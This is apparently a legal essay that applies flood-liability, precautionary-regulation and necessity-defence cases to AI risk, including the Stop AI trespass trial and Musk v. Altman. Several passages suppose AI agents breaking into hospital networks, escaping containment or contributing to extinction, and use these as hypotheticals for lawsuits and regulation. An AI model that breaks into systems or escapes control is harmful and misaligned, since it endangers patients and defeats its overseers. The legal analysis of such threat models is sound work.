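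*P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ*

In their first report, the experts assumed that "sufficient" probability meant at least 50 percent over 30 years, or a return period of about 45 years. A wave with that return period would be eight to ten metres high, and the resulting flood would not reach Lliuya's house. The judges then asked how likely it was that a flood would reach the house.

The experts calculated that a flood would reach the house only if at least 1.4 million cubic metres of ice fell along the length of the lake and raised a wave at least 20 metres high. In December 2024 they put the return period of such an event at well over 1,000 years, and at the hearing in March 2025 they said about 3,000. The table shows the probability over 30 years for various return periods.

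| Return period | Chance within 30 years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 49% | The experts' first reading of "sufficient" probability |
| 100 years | 26% | The standard for flood zones in German water law |
| 1,000 years | 3% | The experts' upper limit for a flood reaching the house |
| 3,000 years | 1% | Their final estimate |

The simulations are the strongest part of this work, because the experts could compare them with real avalanches. The return period is weaker, because it extrapolates from five events in about 20 years to an event expected once in 3,000 years. A curve based on so few events could easily be wrong by a large factor. The record also leaves out the 1941 flood, though the lake and its defences have changed greatly since then, which is a reason to exclude it.

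### The plaintiff's objections

Lliuya's side challenged the estimate on several grounds, including that neither expert knew enough about glaciers. The judges responded by describing both experts' careers at length, including Katzenbach's research on rock avalanches and Hübl's analysis of the deadly 1999 avalanche at Galtür in Austria.

A more serious objection was that the experts had left out rockfalls. Lliuya argued that thawing permafrost weakens the slopes above the lake, and that the greatest danger is now a combined fall of rock and ice. Katzenbach and Hübl replied that the rock there is a hard type, formed deep underground, that seldom collapses, that the lake bed shows no trace of a rockfall in 83 years, and that a Peruvian report warning of rockfalls concerned a different lake. They added that their simulations of very large ice falls would roughly cover a rockfall of two million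 cubic metres.

The thaw also means that statistics based on past events may understate the risk in a warming climate. Lliuya's side wanted the experts to multiply their result by a "climate factor" of two or four. Baker McKenzie reports that Lliuya's own expert put the probability, with warming included, at 10 or even 20 percent. The judges saw no need for the factor, but said the claim would fail even if they applied it to the experts' figure of 1 percent, which would then rise to at most 4 percent.

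Lliuya also argued that two other lakes in the same catchment added to the danger. The judges refused to consider them because he first raised the point in January 2024, long after the site visit. They said that he was a mountain guide and had known about those lakes all along. The 1 percent probability therefore covers only Palcacocha.

Some of his own evidence was not far from the court's. His side said large falls into the lake happen once in a century to once in a millennium, which by the formula means a chance of between 3 and 26 percent over 30 years. The chance of one flooding his house would be lower, because not every large fall would send water that far.

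### Does a greater harm need a lower probability?

The judges accepted in principle that the higher the rank of the threatened interest, the less probability a court should require, and cited the law professor Gsell, whose opinion Lliuya had submitted. But they also agreed with a legal commentary by Spohnheimer that courts should be strict about first-time threats, because the claim already goes further than the words of section 1004. This strictness raises the required probability for all preventive claims, including those about serious harms, and the judges never gave a figure that combined the two principles.

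They were more precise about time, requiring the flood to threaten within 30 years, because they thought nobody could seriously predict the state of the lake for longer. The lake had changed drastically every few decades, through the 1941 flood, an earthquake in 1970 and a landslide in 2003. They did not choose a shorter period because the possible harm was severe and, in an extreme case, included danger to life.

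Lliuya had asked the court to borrow the 100-year standard from German flood planning. It refused, reasoning that a planning rule protects the general public, while section 1004 gives one private party a claim against another over a concrete threat. The standard would not have helped him anyway, because a flood that comes once in 3,000 years falls far outside a 100-year flood zone. Even his expert's estimate of 20 percent, if it covers the same 30 years, implies a return period of about 135 years.

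The judges found both 1 percent and 4 percent too low, but did not say what probability would have been enough. The flood in the experts' estimate would have brought at most about 20 centimetres of water to Lliuya's house, without threatening the structure, and the judges said that a destructive flood was even less likely. They were therefore weighing a very small chance of moderate damage, and their ruling does not settle how German courts would treat a 1 percent chance of many deaths.

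The constitutional court set a much lower threshold of probability in the collider case, but its rule concerns what the state owes its citizens. After the Hamm ruling, a risk that obliges a government to take precautions may still be too small to make a company pay for them.

### What an AI plaintiff would have to bring

Lliuya lost, but his case reached the stage of expert evidence on the danger itself, which none of the collider plaintiffs' cases did. If a German hospital feared that a developer's AI agent would break into its computers and disable them, it could try to build a similar record of expert evidence.

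The hospital's **site** is its own network, which an expert can inspect as Katzenbach and Hübl inspected the lake. A person who fears human extinction is also threatened, but cannot show the court a particular place where the harm would begin.

The hospital would also need a **mechanism**, a series of steps from the developer's conduct to the damage. Lliuya's steps followed physical laws. The hospital's would depend on what an AI agent did in a situation that its developer may not have foreseen, and perhaps on a user's instructions, so the developer would argue that the chain cannot be calculated and involves third parties. The hospital's best answer would be a test in which the same agent, given the same access, repeatedly took the same steps.

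Event data would be harder to find. The experts at Palcacocha had data on five events at one lake, and even that gave them a shaky estimate. Developers replace their AI models within months, so a record of break-ins by older models describes different systems. The judges' reason for stopping at 30 years would also weaken the hospital's case. If nobody can say what AI agents will be like in three years, a court may look no further ahead than that, and harm is less likely to occur in three years than in 30.

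The last requirement is a **model that another expert can rerun**. At the Hamm hearing, the parties' own experts could question the court's experts about inputs such as the density of the falling ice or the point where the flood started. The court's experts had varied many of these inputs and reported which variations brought water to the house. A researcher who estimates the risk of extinction from general judgement gives an opponent no comparable inputs to vary. The hospital could come closer to meeting this requirement with a published test environment and a record of how often the agent broke in under different safeguards.

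Dividing the blame would be easy if one company's agent did the damage. If the hospital claimed instead that several developers had together made the world more dangerous, it would need a common measure of their contributions. That is harder to find for AI than for carbon emissions, because AI models aren't interchangeable the way tonnes of carbon dioxide are.

Much would also depend on what the hospital asked for. The Hamm judges stressed that Lliuya wanted money for protection, not an end to RWE's emissions, and contrasted his claim with a Munich suit to make a carmaker stop selling cars with combustion engines. Germany's highest civil court decided that case in March 2026, and the headnote of Bundesgerichtshof's *Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller bezogen auf das Inverkehrbringen von Pkw mit Verbrennungsmotor* (2026) states that individual companies have no binding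 emissions budgets of their own. A hospital asking the developer to pay for stronger defences would be following Lliuya, while a demand to stop training new models would be closer to the carmaker suit.

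## Asbestos fibres, leaded petrol and benzene: acting before harm is proved

Lliuya had to show that a flood threatened his own house. A public authority doesn't have to show a threat to its own property, because the legislature has given it the job of protecting everybody. It does need evidence, and the companies it restricts often argue in court that it has too little.

Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty alone is no reason to delay action against a serious risk. EU law recognises this as a general principle, but American law does not, so a US court starts from the wording of the particular federal statute.

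### Fibres in Lake Superior

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company crushed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. Duluth and other towns took their drinking water from the lake. The federal government sued in 1972 over ordinary water pollution, and three states joined it. In June 1973 the plaintiffs began to argue that the waste contained fibres much like amosite, a form of asbestos. After 139 days of trial, the judge ordered Reserve to stop at once, which meant closing the plant. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, suspended that order two days later and explained what should replace it in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975).

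Doctors knew that asbestos workers, who breathed in the dust, died of cancer three to four times as often as expected, but nobody knew whether swallowing the fibres did any harm. The workers had somewhat more stomach and bowel cancer than other people, perhaps because they coughed up fibres and swallowed them. One of the plaintiffs' experts calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two thirds as many fibres in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four years, but he assumed the water contained twice as many fibres as the trial judge found.

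The trial judge also ordered a study of tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years. Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, said beforehand that if the study found no appreciable quantity of fibres, he would risk the opinion that there had been no danger so far. It found almost none. The plaintiffs then argued that the samples were too small to be conclusive. The appeal judges concluded that the study did not prove the water safe but did show that there was no emergency.

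They relied most on Arnold Brown, an expert the trial judge had appointed. Brown testified that as a scientist he could not say whether the water was dangerous, but as a physician he wanted the fibres out of it, because asbestos causes cancer in people and nobody knew a safe dose.

The appeal judges did much the same. They wrote that the fibres gave rise to "a reasonable medical concern for the public health", although harm was not "more likely than not". They held that the federal water pollution statute, which covered discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons", extended to potential harm, even under an "acceptable but unproved medical theory".

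The uncertainty counted in Reserve's favour when the judges chose the remedy. The company had 3,367 employees, and their union argued that long unemployment might be a more certain danger to health than the water. The judges saw some merit in this argument. They gave Reserve a reasonable time to start dumping its waste on land, and the company had offered to spend $243 million on the change. They wanted quicker action on the dust from the plant, because the evidence on breathing fibres was stronger, and they let either side ask for a new timetable if the science changed.

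A federal court later set a deadline of 15 April 1980 for ending the discharge into the lake, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*. By then the fear about drinking water had faded. Studies of Duluth's population failed to confirm any serious threat, EBSCO reports. The order was still reasonable given what doctors knew in 1975, but defenders of precaution have to accept that some restrictions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

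### Lead in petrol

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high doses, but people also take it in from food, water and old paint, so the EPA could not isolate the effect of car exhaust. Ethyl Corporation and other companies argued that the agency needed proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm.

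In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit first set aside the leaded petrol rule by two votes to one. The *Reserve Mining* judges borrowed from J. Skelly Wright's dissent. The full D.C. Circuit then reheard *Ethyl* and upheld the rule in 1976 by five votes to four. Wright wrote for the majority and cited *Reserve Mining* in support, so the two rulings are less independent than they look.

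Wright accepted the EPA's reading of "will endanger" as "presents a significant risk of harm". A town can be in danger from a hurricane that then misses it. He reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can qualify as well as a greater risk of a lesser one. In a footnote he added that this trade-off "must be confined to reasonable limits", so a sufficiently remote catastrophe may not count as a danger. His example was a nuclear reactor disaster. The consequences would be horrible, but the same court had thought it so improbable that regulators needed to give it only minimal attention in an environmental impact statement.

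Wright held that the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" from an expert agency protecting health under a precautionary statute, where the science was uncertain. The agency could use trends, preliminary data and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not "hunches or wild guesses". Ethyl objected that lead from exhausts, unlike plagues and storms, had no record of doing damage. Wright replied that an unprecedented danger never has such a record, and that Congress wanted the EPA to act before there was one.

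Wright also let the EPA consider lead from exhausts together with lead from other sources. Suppose 30 micrograms of lead in a given amount of blood is harmless but 60 is harmful. If food and exhaust each contribute 30, neither is dangerous alone, so on Ethyl's argument nobody could regulate either. Wright compared that argument to asking what harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does.

The dissenters' best point was that the EPA had picked its studies without saying why. One survey of seven cities had tested 1,935 people and found at most three with elevated lead. The agency discounted that survey's comparison of lead in air and blood because the survey had not allowed for other sources of lead, then relied on studies with the same defect. The majority answered that diets are roughly the same across a metropolitan area. The dissenters did not believe this was true of Harlem and wealthy Scarsdale,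 and it does seem doubtful.

### Benzene and the significant risk

The U.S. Supreme Court required more evidence in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked benzene to leukaemia, mostly at much higher exposures. OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

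At oral argument in the benzene case, Justice Stevens said, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result," according to the law review note *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*. He later wrote the lead opinion striking down the benzene limit.

The statute covered measures "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens wrote that safe does not mean free of risk. Before setting a limit, OSHA had to find that the workplace posed "significant risks" and that a change in practices could remove or reduce them. Three other justices agreed with him on that. A fifth voted against the rule because he thought Congress had given OSHA too much legislative power.

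In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million of benzene presented a significant risk. Because a significant risk can be small, OSHA could meet this test without showing that a worker would probably get leukaemia.

Stevens gave two examples to show how small a significant risk could be. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2 percent benzene significant. The second risk is a million times the first. Stevens left the agency to choose a threshold between them, adding that his requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

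OSHA may have come closer to meeting the legal test than it realised. An industry witness had estimated that exposure at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a working life of 45 years, that is at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half of Stevens's figure of one in a thousand. OSHA could have accepted this estimate and argued that the risk was significant. Instead, it rejected the estimate, maintained that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely, and relied on its general policy.

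Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) criticises Stevens for inventing the demand for numbers, and warns that it could leave climate regulators to choose between inaction and "pretending more certainty than they really feel". This is partly unfair, because Stevens said that OSHA need not calculate an exact probability or approach scientific certainty, and could lean towards overprotection if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported its assumptions. Still, it is hard to see how an agency would defend calling a risk "significant" without any number.

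### Antibiotics in animal feed

The European case began when the EU banned several antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Regulators feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which made one of the drugs, virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban.

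In 1999 a judge refused to suspend the EU measure challenged in *Pfizer v Council* while the case ran. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he could not rule out the transfer of resistance, and the consequences would be very serious if some human medicines stopped working. A summary by the UN's environment programme (UNEP, 2002) records that the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims in September 2002, including that the EU had misapplied the precautionary principle.

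The case note *Precautionary Principle* quotes the test. The authorities must carry out a risk assessment, but it need not supply "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk". They may not, however, act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that has not been scientifically verified. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate danger in virginiamycin, but the court allowed the politicians to depart from the committee's advice, provided they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The *Ethyl* dissenters wanted roughly the same from the EPA.

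The precautionary principle can also work against a regulator that does too little. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats it as a limit on the EU institutions' discretion that courts can enforce.

### One rule for AI training, four tests

Suppose Congress creates an AI agency and lets it restrict any training that "will endanger public safety". The agency makes a rule requiring developers to test regularly during training whether a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. If the model reaches a set score, training must stop until the agency approves the developer's containment measures. The agency reasons that such a model might escape and disable hospitals or power grids, and that it might be a step towards a system that ends human life.

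| Ruling | A record that would support the rule | Where the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|
| *Reserve Mining* | A reasonable theory of harm that independent experts share, and time for developers to comply | The agency orders an immediate halt without evidence that harm is imminent |
| *Ethyl* | Test results and trends across many models, with reasons for discounting contrary studies | The disaster is too remote for its severity to make up the difference |
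| Benzene | A finding that the risk at the chosen score is probably significant and that a pause would reduce it | The agency presumes that powerful models are dangerous until developers prove otherwise |
| *Pfizer* | A scientific risk assessment, even an inconclusive one | The agency relies on a scenario with no scientific support |

In all four cases scientists already knew that the danger was real in some form. Asbestos killed people who inhaled it, lead poisoned people, benzene caused leukaemia at high doses, and bacteria became resistant to antibiotics. The dispute was about the dose or the route into the body. The agency's fear for hospitals also starts from a known danger, since intruders can disable a hospital's computers. If weaker models have broken into test networks, the agency can argue that a stronger one could break into a hospital's. A claim about human extinction has no comparable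 known danger to start from.

The agency would have the most trouble with the benzene case, even where hospitals are at risk. OSHA had evidence from high exposures and assumed that the danger continued at low ones. The AI agency would have evidence from weaker models and would have to extrapolate to stronger models that nobody has trained yet. It would want results showing how the success rate rises over several generations of models, and evidence linking the test score to what a model can do to a real network. It would also want a reason for setting the threshold at a particular score, because a developer would question one chosen only for being a round number.

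The agency would also have to show that a pause lowers the risk. Developers would say that a foreign competitor will train the same model a few months later. The agency could reply that containment at American companies removes the danger from American training runs, and that *Ethyl* allows it to deal with one source of a danger at a time. I think that reply is good enough for escapes, but weaker for extinction, which one careless developer anywhere might cause.

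Suppose the agency relies on a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. That is 50 times Stevens's one in a thousand, so the estimate is high enough for a regulator. It would probably be too low for a private plaintiff who wanted a preliminary injunction, and the Hamm court thought 4 percent too low to make RWE pay for flood protection. The regulator's problem is the basis of the estimate. Stevens allowed cautious assumptions in interpreting data, but a survey of opinions contains no data on extinction. A developer would call the estimate a guess, and under both *Ethyl* and *Pfizer* a regulator cannot act on a guess.

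The agency should therefore base the rule on the danger to hospitals and power grids, and state that reason in writing when it issues the rule. Stevens stressed that a court judges a standard by the findings the agency made, not by better ones it might have made. He also said that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests below its exposure limit, to learn whether the limit was too high. An AI agency could similarly require developers to report results for models that fall short of the score.

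An agency without the imagined statute would be in a worse position, because Stevens refused to assume, "in the absence of a clear mandate", that Congress had given OSHA unprecedented power over American industry. A regulator who tried to stop AI training under a general consumer protection law would meet the same objection. California's and New York's frontier AI statutes mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

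### Who decides what "endanger" means

In *Ethyl*, Wright gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of the statute. In 1984 the Supreme Court made such deference a general rule, requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. It abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

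*Loper Bright* matters less for the AI rule than it may seem to, because it concerns the meaning of laws. The Court left in place the more lenient review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices. A judge would decide whether "endanger" covers a one-in-a-thousand risk of mass death, but the agency would need only adequate evidence and a reasoned explanation to support its finding that the models present such a risk. Wright's own reading would probably survive, because he also based it on the ordinary meaning of the word and on neighbouring sections of the Act. His fallback argument, that the court would have owed the EPA considerable deference even if it had not fully agreed, no longer holds.

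Congress can also still expressly give an agency discretion. If a statute covered models that "in the agency's judgment" present a significant risk, a court would check that the agency had stayed within that discretion and reasoned properly. Including that phrase in an AI law could be more useful than listing many dangers.

### The risks of restricting

The standard objection to the precautionary principle is that restrictions have risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong version of the principle is useless as a guide, because it forbids both the restricted activity and the restriction itself. The Silver Bay union had made a practical version of this argument, citing unemployment.

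To replace the lead in petrol, for example, many refiners in the 1980s and 1990s chose an additive called MTBE, which also reduced smog. By the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the United States, as McGarity recounts in *MTBE*. Congress had anticipated that kind of problem and required the EPA, before prohibiting an additive, to find that the likely replacement would not be equally dangerous. Wright noted that, read literally, this duty did not apply to the lead rule, which reduced lead but did not prohibit it.

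A pause in AI training could do comparable damage. It might delay medical research or better defences against hackers, or let less careful developers take the lead. Some of those losses would be permanent, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a delayed drug. Supporters of a pause therefore can't defend it simply by saying that delay, unlike extinction, is reversible.

Their better reply is that an agency can answer the objection by comparing the risks, which doesn't require certainty. McGarity blames the MTBE disaster on regulatory failure and identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced it. This supports checking the substitute but gives little reason to keep lead in petrol. The *Reserve Mining* judges also had a way to limit the damage on both sides. They gave the company time, acted faster where the evidence was stronger, and left the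 order open to change. An AI agency could do the same by letting training continue under interim safeguards and setting a date on which its rule lapses unless new evidence supports it.

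## The Stop AI trial: extinction risk as a defence to trespass

Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, joined a group that chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. When prosecutors charged her, she planned to argue that the danger AI posed to humanity excused what she did. This is a necessity defence, under which a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm is not guilty. She did not need standing to raise it, because the state had brought the case.

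### The chained door

Stop AI is a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent international ban on AI development. Its members had been blocking OpenAI's doors since October 2024, KQED reports. On Saturday 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed, Stop AI member Guido Reichstadter told the crowd, "We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action". He then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door.

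The police told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. Kaufmyn and others stayed in front of the door, so officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026). Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot.

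The defence wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify, and in November 2025 a member of its team served him with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A judge quashed it in December (Gazetteer SF, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*). Kaufmyn had cited Altman's words as a reason for the blockade, including his remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". She hoped to reissue the subpoena if the court allowed the necessity defence.

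In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* that this was "because of first amendment issues". The First Amendment protects free speech, so the dismissal does not support the claim about extinction. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, plus fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

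She may be the first person to serve a sentence for protesting against the development of AI. Democracy Now! introduced her as apparently the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had been in the same jail in December 2025, accused of returning to OpenAI's premises against a judge's order.

### What did the jury decide?

Stop AI had announced that the trial would be the first at which "a jury of normal people" considered the threat of extinction. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the technology, testified for Kaufmyn. Neither the prosecutor's announcement nor the press reports record what Begert allowed Russell to say, or whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity.

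Without that information, we cannot tell whether the jurors considered the defence and rejected it. They did if Begert gave the instruction. If he did not, the law required them to convict once the prosecution had proved its case, even if Russell had persuaded them all that AI might cause human extinction.

There are a few hints. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli report, has the jurors unpersuaded that the fear justified breaking the law, which would mean that they considered the question. But it relies on earlier coverage in other countries. Kaufmyn said that the verdict surprised her "given the testimony we had" from Russell, so he probably said something about the danger. He could have done so without any instruction on necessity, for instance to show that her fear was sincere. (In late April a federal judge had barred him from discussing extinction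 in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).)

It is doubtful that Kaufmyn was entitled to the instruction under California law. On 30 April 2026, less than six weeks before prosecutors announced her conviction, the state's Court of Appeal decided a case involving another group of activists who had trespassed to prevent what they saw as a greater harm.

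### California's six requirements

Wayne Hsiung, a founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, led several hundred activists onto an egg farm in 2018 and advised those who entered a duck farm the next year. They removed birds that they believed were suffering. In *People v. Hsiung* (2026), the appeal judges agreed with the trial judge that he could not use the necessity defence. A Californian defendant who relies on it must prove six things to the ordinary civil standard:

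1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
4. She actually believed that the acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed it too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

If even one of these lacks substantial evidence, the judge may keep the whole defence from the jury. Kaufmyn would easily have satisfied the last one.

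**The emergency requirement** is the weakest part of her case. In November 2025 she spoke of "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Californian courts require a much more immediate threat. In a 1974 case, a prisoner escaped because fellow inmates were about to attack her sexually, and the court let her argue necessity only because the threat was specific and in the immediate future. Hsiung had video of birds that already looked sick or injured. The judges still found no emergency, because the activists had taken legal advice, consulted a vet and trained volunteers well in advance, and had timed both protests around a conference. Stop AI also came prepared, bringing a chain and a padlock to an office it had blocked before, and the harm it wanted to prevent had not begun.

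Her best reply is that the chance to prevent extinction may disappear long before anyone dies. Reichstadter compared humanity to people being pushed towards a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is". On this view, the last chance to act must be imminent, but the harm can be years away. This is a sensible way to think about an irreversible disaster, and the *Hsiung* judges acknowledged in a footnote that some versions of the defence treat immediacy as only one factor in whether the defendant's belief was reasonable. But if no one knows how close the edge is, a defendant cannot prove that it was close on 22 February 2025.

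The size of the feared harm does not help her. In the leaded petrol case, Judge Wright let a regulator act on a smaller risk when the harm would be greater, but California's emergency requirement has no such sliding scale. The threat must be immediate, as when a prisoner fears an attack that night, so a fear that everyone will die in two years does not qualify.

**A lawful alternative** would also defeat the defence. Hsiung said he had contacted the authorities dozens of times. The judges doubted this was enough, because he had never made a sworn complaint to a magistrate, who would have had to order a search of the farm. Kaufmyn had no equivalent procedure, since training an AI model is legal, but she could lobby, protest on the sidewalk or sue. Four nonprofits sued five AI companies in November 2026 to freeze frontier development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies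 to Freeze Development*). A protester could answer that a lawsuit with no chance of success is not an adequate alternative. But if such a suit fails because the harm is too remote, the necessity defence will probably fail for the same reason.

The closest precedent is *In re Weller* (1985), about people who trespassed at a nuclear missile plant. The protesters needed no expert to establish that nuclear missiles can kill millions of people, but they lost because they had not shown that they lacked a legal way to oppose the missiles. Justice Clinton White wrote that people who defy the law "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions", even if historians later approve. Kaufmyn could therefore have lost even after proving that all of Russell's fears about AI were justified.

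Courts also refuse the defence when the legislature has already weighed the competing harms. Californian judges have rejected it for a demonstrator at an abortion clinic and a woman who hoarded cats to save them from being put down, because state law allowed what each wanted to prevent. This objection to AI protesters' use of the defence became stronger when California enacted its frontier AI statute seven months after the blockade. A prosecutor can now argue that legislators considered catastrophic risk and chose to require disclosure without stopping development.

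**Proportion** looks like the easiest requirement to meet, because chaining a door does far less harm than human extinction. The comparison should count only the danger that the blockade averted, but even that may be enough. Suppose the publicity lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight lives in expectation, which outweighs the loss of access to a closed office. But the one in a billion is invented, and the blockade might as easily have raised the risk by discrediting the cause. The same reasoning would also excuse almost any non-violent crime committed to prevent a feared extinction, so courts have good reason to insist on the other requirements.

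**Belief** has to be sincere and reasonable. Nobody seems to have doubted that Kaufmyn was afraid, and her fear had respectable support. Stop AI often cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI could "wipe us out". But she also had to believe that chaining the door was necessary to prevent this, and a reasonable person had to agree. A juror could accept Hinton's estimate and still doubt that padlocking the door on a Saturday would make any difference. The defendants' own statements did not help their case. One of them had invited the crowd to join "this act of civil disobedience", and they told KQED that they were going to trial to raise awareness. Russell and Altman could have testified about the danger, which was the best-supported part of the case, but not about whether the padlock would reduce it.

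The defence would fit an engineer who finds that a model is breaking into a hospital's computers, cannot reach anyone with authority, and breaks into a locked server room to cut the power. She would have minutes to act, and cutting the power would stop the harm. Her evidence would be the system's logs, so she would not need to argue that AI could cause extinction.

### The pastor on the railway line

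Washington's Supreme Court was more generous to a climate protester, holding in *State v. Spokane County District Court* (2021) that he had offered enough evidence to argue necessity to a jury. George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, had stood on a railway line in Spokane in 2016 to block trains carrying coal and oil. Washington's standard version of the defence has no separate emergency requirement, and the dispute was mainly about whether he had reasonable lawful alternatives. The court accepted that a history of failed attempts to use such alternatives could be evidence that they were not reasonable.

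Hsiung relied on this ruling, but the Californian judges wrote that they "respectfully disagree" with it where it conflicts with California cases. An AI protester might therefore get the defence to a jury in Seattle but not in San Francisco. She would still have a harder case than Taylor, whose experts could point to warming already measured and to fuel that would add to it. Taylor himself had won only the right to make his argument to a jury, which could still reject it.

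### An honest mistake about the law

The appeal court rejected Hsiung's necessity argument but overturned two of his three convictions on a related ground. Conspiracy and trespassing with intent to interfere with a lawful business both require specific intent, a particular aim beyond the act itself. A defendant who honestly misunderstood the law may lack that intent. Hsiung had carried a law professor's written opinion that necessity would justify entering the egg farm, and a former federal prosecutor had given similar advice about the duck farm. The trial judge kept that advice from the jury. The appeal judges held that the jury should have heard it, because if Hsiung honestly believed it, he did not mean to break the law, even though the advice was wrong.

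His third conviction, for refusing to leave private property, stood. That offence requires only general intent, so a mistake about the law is no excuse. Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, notes that the offence is also easier to prove and can bring up to six months in jail.

One of Kaufmyn's convictions was for the same kind of business trespass as Hsiung's, so the ruling could have given her a partial defence. Reichstadter's speech about a "right of necessity" is some evidence that the group believed its protest was lawful. Advice from an independent lawyer before the protest would have been much stronger evidence. Simpson warns that a legal opinion written to suit the activists would probably count against their good faith.

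The state's lawyers think the ruling goes too far. "In short, a belief in necessity is now a defense," one of them wrote, as quoted in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026). They also object that it lets defendants rely on their own moral code. That is an exaggeration, since the judges required an honest belief that the conduct was lawful, and a protester who merely thinks it is right does not qualify. The criticism is stronger for the trespass charge. The judges relied on older conspiracy cases, in which the crime was agreeing to do something the defendants knew was unlawful. Business trespass requires intent to interfere with a business, and a person who chains its door has that intent whatever she believes about the law. By July 2026, both Hsiung and the state had asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision.

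## Extinction risk as expert testimony in Musk v. Altman

Stuart Russell had been an expert witness in a much larger case before he testified for Kaufmyn in June 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and others in 2024, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission for profit. His lawyers wanted Russell to tell the jury how dangerous AI could become, and OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop him. She gave written reasons for what she let him say.

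### What an expert may tell a federal jury

Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw, heard or did. Experts may also give opinions. Jurors often cannot check these opinions themselves, so Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to screen them. The expert must be qualified, and the party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied.

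Rule 702's "more likely than not" standard applies to the quality of the expert's work, not to the probability of the feared event. An epidemiologist with a sound study may testify that a drug causes a stroke in one patient in a thousand, and the rule would also allow a well-founded estimate of a small risk of extinction.

The U.S. Supreme Court suggested how to judge a method in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. A judge may ask:

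- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other experts have reviewed it and journals have published it
- how often it gives wrong answers
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

These questions are not a checklist, and judges may set aside those that do not suit the subject.

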